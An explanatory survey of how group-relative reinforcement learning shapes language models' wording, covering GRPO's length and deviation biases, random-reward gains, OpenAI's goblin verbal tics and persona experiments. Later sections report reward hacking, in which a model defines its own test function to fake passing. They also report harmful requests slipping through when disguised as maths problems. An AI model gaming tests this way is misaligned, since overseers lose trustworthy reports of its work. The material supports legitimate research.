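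Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by answer length. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, they grew less, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. A Llama model with extra pretraining in mathematics showed the same difference in length. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, it suggests that some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning came from the GRPO formula rather than from any benefit of longer reasoning.

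You can't tell from an algorithm's name whether a run had this bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it.

On some tasks, the bias can also shorten answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length increased their effect on the model's updates, which would have taught it to list fewer objects. To avoid this, the developers switched to Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor.

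### Averaging over answers or over tokens

DAPO averages over all tokens in the group instead. Suppose the two correct answers in the group of eight have 400 tokens each. Of the six wrong ones, one has 100 tokens, one has 1,000 and four have 525, which makes 4,000 tokens in all. The two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, −0.577, but get different penalties:

| Averaging rule | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
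|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | −0.00072 | −0.00007 | −0.072 | −0.072 |
| Per token (DAPO) | −0.00014 | −0.00014 | −0.014 | −0.144 |

Averaging per token removes the discount for long wrong answers. (Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor does this too.) But it has a side effect, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call sign-length coupling. With k correct answers out of G and N tokens in total, they rewrite the objective as

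$$J_{\text{token}}\;\propto\;\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar L_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar L_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

L̄₊ and L̄₋ are the average lengths of the correct and the wrong answers, and δ̄₊ and δ̄₋ are the average token terms without their advantages. If wrong answers are longer, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones. In the example, the average lengths are 400 and 533, so the upward pushes total 0.346 and the downward pushes total 0.462. Under per-answer averaging, both total 0.433.

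The two rules therefore cancel the push on different kinds of incidental wording, assuming that every occurrence of a phrase responds equally to a push. Per-token averaging cancels the push on a phrase that occurs once in every answer, but per-answer averaging does not when lengths differ. Per-answer averaging exactly cancels the push on a habit that recurs at a steady rate, such as a "so" every 50 tokens, because dividing by length turns the number of occurrences into a rate. Per-token averaging makes such a habit less likely if the wrong answers are longer, because they contain more occurrences.

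Huang and colleagues propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers. In the example, both sides again total 0.433, and all tokens in wrong answers get the same penalty. A phrase that occurs once per answer still gets a net push when correct and wrong answers differ in average length.

They compared the three rules on two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems. After 500 steps, average accuracy over six benchmarks was:

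| Model and training data | Per answer | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings. The three rules' peak scores during training were never more than 1.4 points apart, so the choice mostly affected how well a model kept its gains. Per-token averaging did worst with Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were longer than its correct ones by a wider margin. That fits the formula, but Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not wording, so the predictions about incidental phrases remain untested.

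### Dividing by the group's deviation

In the covariance rule, the push on a phrase contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Removing the division by the standard deviation changes that factor to p(1 − p). In a group of eight with one correct answer, this lowers the strongest possible push from 2.65 to 0.875. With four correct answers, the strongest possible push falls from 4 to 2.

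Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives more influence to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. The effect is larger in bigger groups. Without the division, a group of 64 rollouts with 32 successes can push a phrase 16 times as hard as one with a single success. The division reduces that ratio to four.

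This bias favours whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so it doesn't consistently favour or disfavour any particular phrase. On these questions, a single answer often has the only positive or only negative advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the advantage of a single wrong answer among eight from −0.875 to −2.646.

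Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant that multiplies all the rewards. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the AdamW optimiser also cancels it if there is no KL penalty. The constant does matter in a run that has the penalty but not the division, as the original Dr. GRPO formula would allow. Rewards ten times as large then make the penalty ten times weaker by comparison, which leaves incidental wording freer to drift.

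### Openings that all answers share

Dividing by length also upsets the balance of advantages at an opening that several rollouts share. Fontana and colleagues show that the update multiplies the gradient of each shared token by a single number:

$$W=\sum_{i\in\text{sharers}}\omega_i A_i$$

Here ωᵢ is the weight the method gives rollout i. With equal weights, W is zero whenever the whole group shares the opening. With GRPO's unequal weights, the length of one answer can determine the sign of W. Suppose all eight answers in the group of 4,000 tokens begin with "To solve this". The correct answers contribute +0.00108 and the wrong ones −0.00134, so the opening becomes less likely. The 100-token answer alone accounts for more than half of the negative contribution. If it had been 1,000 tokens long, W would have been +0.00039 and the opening would have become more likely.

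Changes at the start of an answer matter because the policy generates the rest of the answer from its opening. Fontana and colleagues derive the effect but report no experiments on it. It may often be small, because an opening that all eight rollouts share usually had a high probability π already, and the factor 1 − π then reduces the update.

### Momentum carries updates past the clipping limit

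AdamW keeps a running average of gradients, typically weighting the old average at nine tenths and the new gradient at one tenth. When a token reaches the clipping limit, its contribution to the new gradient drops to zero, but the average still includes its earlier gradients.

Fontana and colleagues calculate what happens if all reward gradients disappear at the same moment. The running average then shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step. AdamW divides it by the square root of a second running average, that of the squared gradients, which also shrinks. With a typical decay of 0.95 for this second average, each step has

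$$\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.95}}\approx 0.92$$

times the size of the one before. The fifth step past the limit is still about two thirds as large as the last step before it, and the five together move the weights almost as far as four full steps would.

A real batch rarely loses all its gradients at once, because other tokens stay within their limits and contribute gradients in other directions. This overshoot also cannot occur in a run that takes only one update per round of sampling, as *DeepSeekMath*'s does. *DAPO* takes sixteen updates per round, which gives the overshoot more chances to occur. The overshoot also changes everything coupled to the clipped tokens, so clipping limits unrewarded changes less tightly than its formula suggests.

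### Rare tokens cause most of the movement

Because of the factor 1 − π, unlikely tokens get the largest pushes on their own logits. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extend this to the whole network. They prove that the gradient δ which one token sends back to any layer has a size between two bounds:

$$c\,|A|\,(1-\pi)\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert\;\le\;d\,|A|\,(1-\pi)$$

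The constants c and d depend on the layers (the small KL term is left out here). If c and d were equal, the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.05 would be 95 times as large as that of a token with a probability of 0.99.

Yang and colleagues tested the consequences by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one test, they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only on those tokens did. Most of the change in these high-probability tokens therefore came from other tokens' gradients. When the update used all tokens, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens with a positive advantage became more likely, which is consistent with the token flipping that Cheng and colleagues found.

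Two methods reduce the imbalance. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by απ + 1 − α, where π is the token's probability. With α at 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.05 keeps 72 per cent of its advantage, and one with a probability of 0.95 keeps 99 per cent. Lopti updates the rare tokens first and the common ones afterwards, so the later update can correct some of the unintended changes. Reversing the order made training collapse after the fourth pass through the data. On the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over plain GRPO by 36 per cent, and Lopti improved it by 39 per cent. On mathematics benchmarks, average gains for a 7-billion-parameter model were between 0.6 and 1.3 points.

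The remedies also changed the models' vocabulary. Yang and colleagues counted six categories of reasoning words in the puzzle solutions. Compared with plain GRPO, both remedies made words of analysis and causation more frequent and words that mark assumptions and conclusions less frequent. The reward covered only the required tags and the final answer, and it was the same in all runs. The words that became more frequent were also the ones more common in high-scoring answers, so the shift may come from better puzzle solving rather than directly from the weights.

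### Training on random rewards

All these settings distort a reward that still carries information about the answers. Random rewards carry none, so any lasting change must come from the algorithm, from what the model had already learned, or from chance updates like those that affected "let me see".

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a series of increasingly poor rewards. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the model started at just under 50 per cent. Shao and colleagues report these gains:

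| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random assignment) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. This is harder to explain than the result for wrong answers, because a random reward can't favour any kind of output. An answer has to be complete and readable to match even a wrong label, so rewarding those matches can still favour well-formed solutions.

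Training with spurious rewards also changed the model's style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, although it had no way to run the code. This model's answers were more often correct when they included code, so a shift towards code could raise accuracy even if the model learned nothing about mathematics.

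*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models, unlike Qwen, improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

### How clipping could favour likely text

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Suppose a token's advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and updates for other tokens have already changed its probability since sampling. With ε at 0.2, there are three cases:

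- If the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, clipping has no effect. The upward and downward pushes are equally likely, and the average push is zero.
- If the ratio is above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push but leaves the downward one. The average push is down.
- If the ratio is below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push but leaves the upward one. The average push is up.

For most tokens, clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards its value at sampling when it passes the upper or lower limit. A token that started at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, so on average it is never pushed down, but it is still pushed up when its probability falls below 0.72. Every token that started above 1/1.2 = 0.83 is likewise pushed only up on average. Over many updates, random rewards then make the policy favour outputs that were already likely, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B included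 reasoning in code.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in two ways. They deleted it from the objective, or they took only one update per round of sampling, which kept the ratio at 1 and left nothing to clip. Random rewards then no longer gave a reliable gain, which is good evidence that clipping mattered in their setup. But clipping also keeps training stable, so the result doesn't show that the average upward push on likely tokens was large enough to explain the 21-point gain.

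Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive an upper bound on the total effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that it is too small to act as a learning signal. Like Shao and colleagues, they find that clipping makes the policy's outputs more predictable, but they also find that greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. They report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models as well, and relate the gains to how strong a model already is. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so only the Llama results are evidence about model families other than Qwen.

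### Prompts, memorised problems and the dispute in 2026

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any training and found that its accuracy on MATH-500 depended heavily on the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. It scored 0 with the template from DeepSeek-R1, 50.6 with Qwen's own and 69.0 with none. Removing Qwen's template raised accuracy by 18 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection in an online critique that compares the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official ones. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse.

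Another explanation is memorisation. MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, so its problems may have been in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. If the model has memorised solutions, any training that makes likely text even more likely can lead it to produce them.

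*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this idea with newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. With random or wrong rewards, accuracy stayed at its starting level or rose slightly and unstably, which the paper attributes to the model learning the answer format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links gains from spurious rewards to memorisation.

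The memorisation and clipping explanations are compatible. Clipping could explain why likely text becomes more likely, and memorisation could explain why that text scores well on an old benchmark. The failure on new problems is evidence against the idea that random rewards improve reasoning in general, but it doesn't show what changed the policy.

The dispute continued through 2026. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference, still attributes the gains to clipping. *Checking the Checkers*, from October, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds agreement that what a model learned in pretraining can outweigh the reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

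These objections apply less to the rise in answers with code, from 65 to over 90 per cent, than to the accuracy figures, because counting those answers doesn't depend on the benchmark's answer key. The rise could still have more than one cause, since the memorised solutions may contain code. Repeating the training with and without clipping, and counting code in answers to newly written problems, would help separate the effect of clipping from that of memorisation.

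## Does a style rewarded under one instruction spread to other prompts?

Chat models often learn several writing styles. A system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, sets the style, and during training a separate reward can score how well each answer fits it. Rewarding playful answers under one system prompt may also make the model more playful under others. OpenAI has reported such a change in its own commercial models.

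### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the change first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to check them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52 per cent. The model mostly used both words in metaphors.

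*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring although the situation hardly calls for it, so a word count alone can't identify one. OpenAI later added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to its list of tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

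OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed the instruction when GPT-5.5 came out, and that OpenAI published its explanation the following week.

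### Which steps the evidence shows

OpenAI's explanation has four steps. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words, those words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they then spread to other prompts, and the reuse of sampled answers as training texts increased their use further. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

OpenAI compared the scores of answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher, with a positive difference in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. By the covariance rule, this comparison is the one that matters in group-relative training, although OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used. The audit is correlational, and answers with a goblin may have been more playful in other ways that the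 reward may have responded to. Replacing the goblin with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself raised the score. If the training used one advantage per answer, as GRPO does, the word would get the same advantage whether the reward responded to it or to the rest of the answer.

OpenAI also found that the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training. Together with the audit, this makes the reward the likely cause. A second run without the reward would have confirmed it, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

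Mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI inferred that the rise without the prompt came from the Nerdy reward. This is a reasonable inference because OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt and no other reward stood out as clearly in the comparison. However, some other reward that applied everywhere could also have favored creature words more weakly.

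The role of reused answers is the least certain step. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given texts. If those answers mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more often, and the next round of answers contains even more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, so such a loop was possible, but this doesn't show how much it contributed. The increase in GPT-5.5 doesn't show this either, because the model's training began before OpenAI knew that the reward was a problem and may have included both the reward and the texts.

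An ablation, which removes one ingredient and keeps the rest, could separate the effect of the reward from that of the SFT loop. OpenAI reports none that isolates the SFT loop, and its fix changed both ingredients by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. A reward can change outputs on other prompts through shared weights within a single run, whereas fine-tuning on reused texts trains the habit in directly under whatever prompts accompany them.

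### Equal percentages, unequal amounts

"Nearly the same relative proportion" can describe very different amounts. In OpenAI's figures, Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

Suppose Nerdy responses start with 7.8 goblin mentions per 1,000 and other responses with 0.1 (invented rates in that ratio), and training triples both. The Nerdy rate rises by 15.6 per 1,000 and the other rate by only 0.2, which a user without the Nerdy prompt would hardly notice. But there are 39 times as many other responses, so in a million responses, the Nerdy ones would contain 390 extra mentions and the rest 195. A third of the increase would occur in responses where goblin mentions were not rewarded.

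A change that ignores the prompt would also produce an equal relative rise. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's logit roughly triples its probability, whether it started at 0.0078 or 0.0001. If training had tied the word more closely to the Nerdy prompt, its probability would have risen by a larger percentage under that prompt than under others.

### How much of a push reaches other prompts

A simplified model shows what determines the split. Let the logit of "goblin" be b + ws. Here b is a weight that acts under every prompt, s measures how strongly the network registers the Nerdy prompt (zero when the prompt is absent), and w is the weight that connects the two. Under the Nerdy prompt, the logit rises at the rate 1 as b increases and at the rate s as w increases. A gradient step therefore raises b by some amount δ and w by sδ. The logit goes up by (1 + s²)δ with the prompt and by δ without it,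 so

$$\frac{\text{change without the prompt}}{\text{change with the prompt}}=\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

This is the coupling formula for two hidden states, (1, s) under the Nerdy prompt and (1, 0) elsewhere. If the word becomes 40 times as common under the Nerdy prompt, it becomes 40 times as common elsewhere when s is 0, 6.3 times as common when s is 1, and 1.4 times as common when s is 3.

Group-relative training compares Nerdy answers only with other Nerdy answers, so a policy that mentions goblins everywhere receives the same reward as one that mentions them only when asked to be nerdy.

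Figures for the released models suggest a more uneven spread than OpenAI saw in its training samples. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for several personalities. The last column converts each rise to the logit scale, on which the model above works:

| Personality | Rise in mentions | Times as common | Rise in logit, compared with Nerdy |
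|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 3,881% | 39.8 | 100% |
| Quirky | 737% | 8.4 | 58% |
| Friendly | 265% | 3.7 | 35% |
| Default | 64% | 1.6 | 13% |

Mentions fell under the remaining two personalities, Efficient and Professional. The order fits the idea that a habit spreads most to the instructions that resemble the rewarded one. But these figures compare two releases, and much else may have changed between them, including the rewards for the other personalities. People using different personalities also ask different things. The figures therefore don't contradict the near-equal rise in the training samples, but they show that it didn't carry over to the finished products.

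### Training on goblins under different prompts

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *Echo Chamber*'s) tested the same kind of spread under controlled conditions. Its goblin experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they test how a habit spreads between prompts but not whether a group-relative reward would spread it the same way.

To create the training data, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B up to 10,000 ordinary user requests, with an instruction to be a nerdy, playful mentor and always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that included one. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, the model cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers then replaced the instruction with a different system prompt, the same one for every example, and fine-tuned a model on the result. They did this with 15 different prompts. Some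 described an angel, a journalist, a merchant, a secretary, a cyborg or an amnesiac. Others included "You are a helpful assistant", a string of random characters and the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

They did the same for three other behaviours, which were short reasoning, agreement with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task. Four behaviours, 15 prompts and two starting models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts:

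$$\text{narrowness}=B_{\text{train}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}B_s$$

B is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour or, for short reasoning, the percentage reduction in length. The sum runs over the n other prompts, excluding any that ask for the behaviour. Narrowness equals the behaviour's rate on its own prompt if the behaviour never appears on the others, and zero if the behaviour is equally common on all prompts.

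Both models mentioned goblins more often under the training prompt than under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others, and Llama in 60.1 and 50.5 per cent. The other prompts included a version of the Codex instruction that forbids mentioning irrelevant creatures. Reward hacking rates were nearly the same under the training prompt and the others, at 69.0 and 69.5 per cent for Qwen and 87.9 and 87.1 per cent for Llama.

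When training used a more distinctive role, goblins rarely appeared under other prompts. Averaged over three such prompts, the goblin rate was 63.8 per cent under the training prompt and 0.4 per cent elsewhere. Training with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the closest reproduction of OpenAI's case, also produced little spread, with a gap of 61.9 points between the two rates.

One possible reason for the difference is training history. Zhao and colleagues also trained some models in two stages, first without any system prompt and then under one of the roles:

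| Goblin training | Rate under the role's prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Role only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then role | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training only under a role left the rate of goblin mentions on other prompts close to zero. After general goblin training, training under a role raised that rate by another 21.6 points. Rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have spread in the same way if earlier SFT had already taught OpenAI's models to mention creatures without that prompt. The loop that OpenAI describes would then make each later round of rewards spread more easily. But every answer in the first stage of this experiment mentioned a goblin, whereas goblins presumably appeared far less often in OpenAI's data.

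### The default persona as an explanation

Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a chat model plays unless instructed otherwise. They propose that this persona also influences how the model behaves in other roles. One sign of this is that a model they fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, still accepted 26 per cent of them when a system prompt told it to refuse. On their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the effects spread widely, while training under a distant prompt changes only the role set by that prompt.

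To measure how close the prompts were before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged the hidden states at the last input token. The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their averages. Training prompts farther from the default gave narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, though the strength of the correlation varied between behaviours. They say that distance predicts which of several training prompts will give the narrower habit, but not how far the habit will spread.

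To find where in the input the habit depends on the training, they also ran a fine-tuned model with its hidden states at certain positions replaced by those of the untrained model. Replacing the states at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour in models with narrow habits, while in models with broad habits the states at the markers that open the assistant's turn mattered more. These markers are the same in every conversation. In the reward-hacking model trained as a helpful assistant, replacing the states at these markers at a single layer cut the rate from 72 to 46 per cent.

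A direct test changed the distance itself. Before the goblin training, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer 8,000 web texts under the Nerdy-style prompt just as it would without a system prompt. The two rows below it in the table are comparisons, one that moved the Nerdy-style prompt towards the competitor role and one that moved a different pair of prompts together:

| First stage | Distance of Nerdy-style prompt from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, agreeing with wrong answers | Narrowness, reward hacking |
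|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy-style moved to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy-style moved to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated roles moved together | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The explanation fits the reward hacking results well, since narrowness vanished along with the distance and did not fall in the unrelated comparison. It fits agreement with wrong answers less well, because almost half of the drop in narrowness also occurred in the unrelated comparison, where the distance barely changed. It fits the goblins worst. Nearly all of the distance disappeared, but narrowness fell by only 10.6 points and stayed far above the 16.6 and 9.6 points measured for the helpful-assistant prompt. Something other than this distance must have kept the goblins tied to the prompt.

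The correlation may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a hierarchy of personas. In the model with b, w and s, a prompt that changes the hidden states more has a larger s, so the habit spreads less. Either way, an unusual prompt is not enough to confine a habit. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice with a session number as the system prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 57 per cent of the time with the number and 49 per cent without it. When the prompt instead described an artificial life form born from alchemy, the rates were 67 per cent with the prompt and 28 per cent without it.

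### Reward hacking with GRPO

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode for 200 updates, each with 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. Each problem statement named a function, run_tests(), that would judge the solution, but a flaw let the model define this function itself. An answer earned the full 3 points if it passed the real tests or if its own run_tests() ran without an error, and 0.5 points more if the code compiled.

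In all the training runs but one, the system prompt described an expert Python programmer and asked for correct code. The exception, in the last row of the table, used a prompt that explained the flaw and permitted the model to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues then measured how often each model gave a wrong solution together with a fake test, under the programmer prompt and three others:

| Training | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Prompt forbidding reward hacking | Average accuracy |
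|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO | 49.8 | 41.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.3 |
| GRPO with a penalty on drift under the default prompt | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.2 |
| GRPO under a prompt that permits the hack | 42.7 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

With plain GRPO, the exploit was about as common under prompts that never appeared in training as under the training prompt (a narrowness of −0.2 points), even when the prompt forbade it. Results varied by six to nine points between runs, so the differences between the four prompts mean little.

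This is strong evidence that behaviour learned through GRPO can spread to other instructions, but only for one kind of behaviour. The hack earned full reward during training, while a verbal tic is at most loosely connected to the score. The problems were also all of the same type and always mentioned run_tests(), so the prompts differed only in the sentence or two before the problem. Zhao and colleagues repeated fine-tuning under several training prompts but did not do the same with plain GRPO, so their explanation based on distance from the default persona remains untested for group-relative training.

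The fourth row shows what Zhao and colleagues call persona-preserving regularization. This method applies a KL penalty to answers without a system prompt, to keep them close to the original model's, but not to answers under the training prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, it confined the habit to the training prompt. Qwen's goblin rate rose slightly under the helpful-assistant prompt, from 56.0 to 61.0 per cent, while its average under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5. In GRPO, the same method removed the hack even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy samples, so if the penalty makes the exploit rarer under every prompt, there is seldom an exploit to reward. Supervised fine-tuning supplies examples regardless. The GRPO result shows that the method can prevent an exploit, but not that it can keep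 a style strong under one prompt and absent under the rest.

### Other experiments that reward a habit in one place

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces the first two steps of the goblin case with GRPO. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with a judge designed to favour certain words, formats, tones or self-praise, one bias at a time. The biases towards words and self-praise led to reward hacking on both datasets. After a certain point, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. The start and speed of this divergence varied widely. Some of the affected models' scores hardly dropped on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The favoured words could still have appeared in those answers, because an extra phrase need not make an answer worse.

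In the experiment with the names Alice and Bob, an incidental style spread completely. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded only answers to A prompts, but the model came to say "I am Alice" on B prompts too. Under that name it refuses B prompts, so its accuracy on them fell from 40 per cent to zero, although both kinds of prompt used identical questions. The same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models and in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When training used B prompts instead, the model came to use Bob on both kinds of prompt, and its accuracy on A prompts collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose between the names regardless of the label. This means that s in the simplified model was close to zero, so training pushed the model towards the rewarded name almost equally on both kinds of prompt.

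Models can also learn to favour an answer's position. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics questions in which option A was the rewarded position. On 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for versions trained without the bias. On a single question that offered a harmful option and honest work, a biased model followed position rather than content: swapping the two options changed its rate of choosing harm by about 84 percentage points, while the control models barely changed. One question is too few to generalise from, but the MMLU results show that the preference for A extended to subjects outside mathematics.

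Unlike the experiments above, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used rewards to train the model to behave differently on other prompts. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the plain versions. Harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent, with barely any rise on the plain ones.

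## How far does training on one task change behaviour on others?

The experiments on goblins and fake tests checked whether a rewarded habit also appeared under other instructions. Training on one task can also change how well a model does another. For example, DeepSeek's training on English mathematics raised scores on Chinese benchmarks. The less two tasks have in common, the harder it is to trace the change to the reward, because any long training run alters a model in many ways. The choice of comparison run therefore matters as much as the size of the effect.

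### One training problem

Training on one mathematics problem can improve accuracy on others, the closest kind of transfer. When Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, rewarding correct answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose almost as much as after training on the full set.

A single problem can't contain the methods needed for 500 others, so most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. The coupling formula suggests how training on one problem could bring them out. Because the prompt never changes, successive updates may push the model in similar directions, so that their small effects on other prompts add up. Updates become rarer as the model improves, but they continue because even at a success rate of 95 per cent, about a third of groups of eight contain a wrong answer.

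However, random rewards gave the same model most of this gain, so the correct reward may have contributed little. Memorised test problems may also explain part of both results.

### Longer problems and new settings

Researchers can rule out memorisation more easily when they control all of a model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on ten billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem, so they could set the number of arithmetic operations and the story separately. They then ran GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and a small KL penalty. When testing the models, they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

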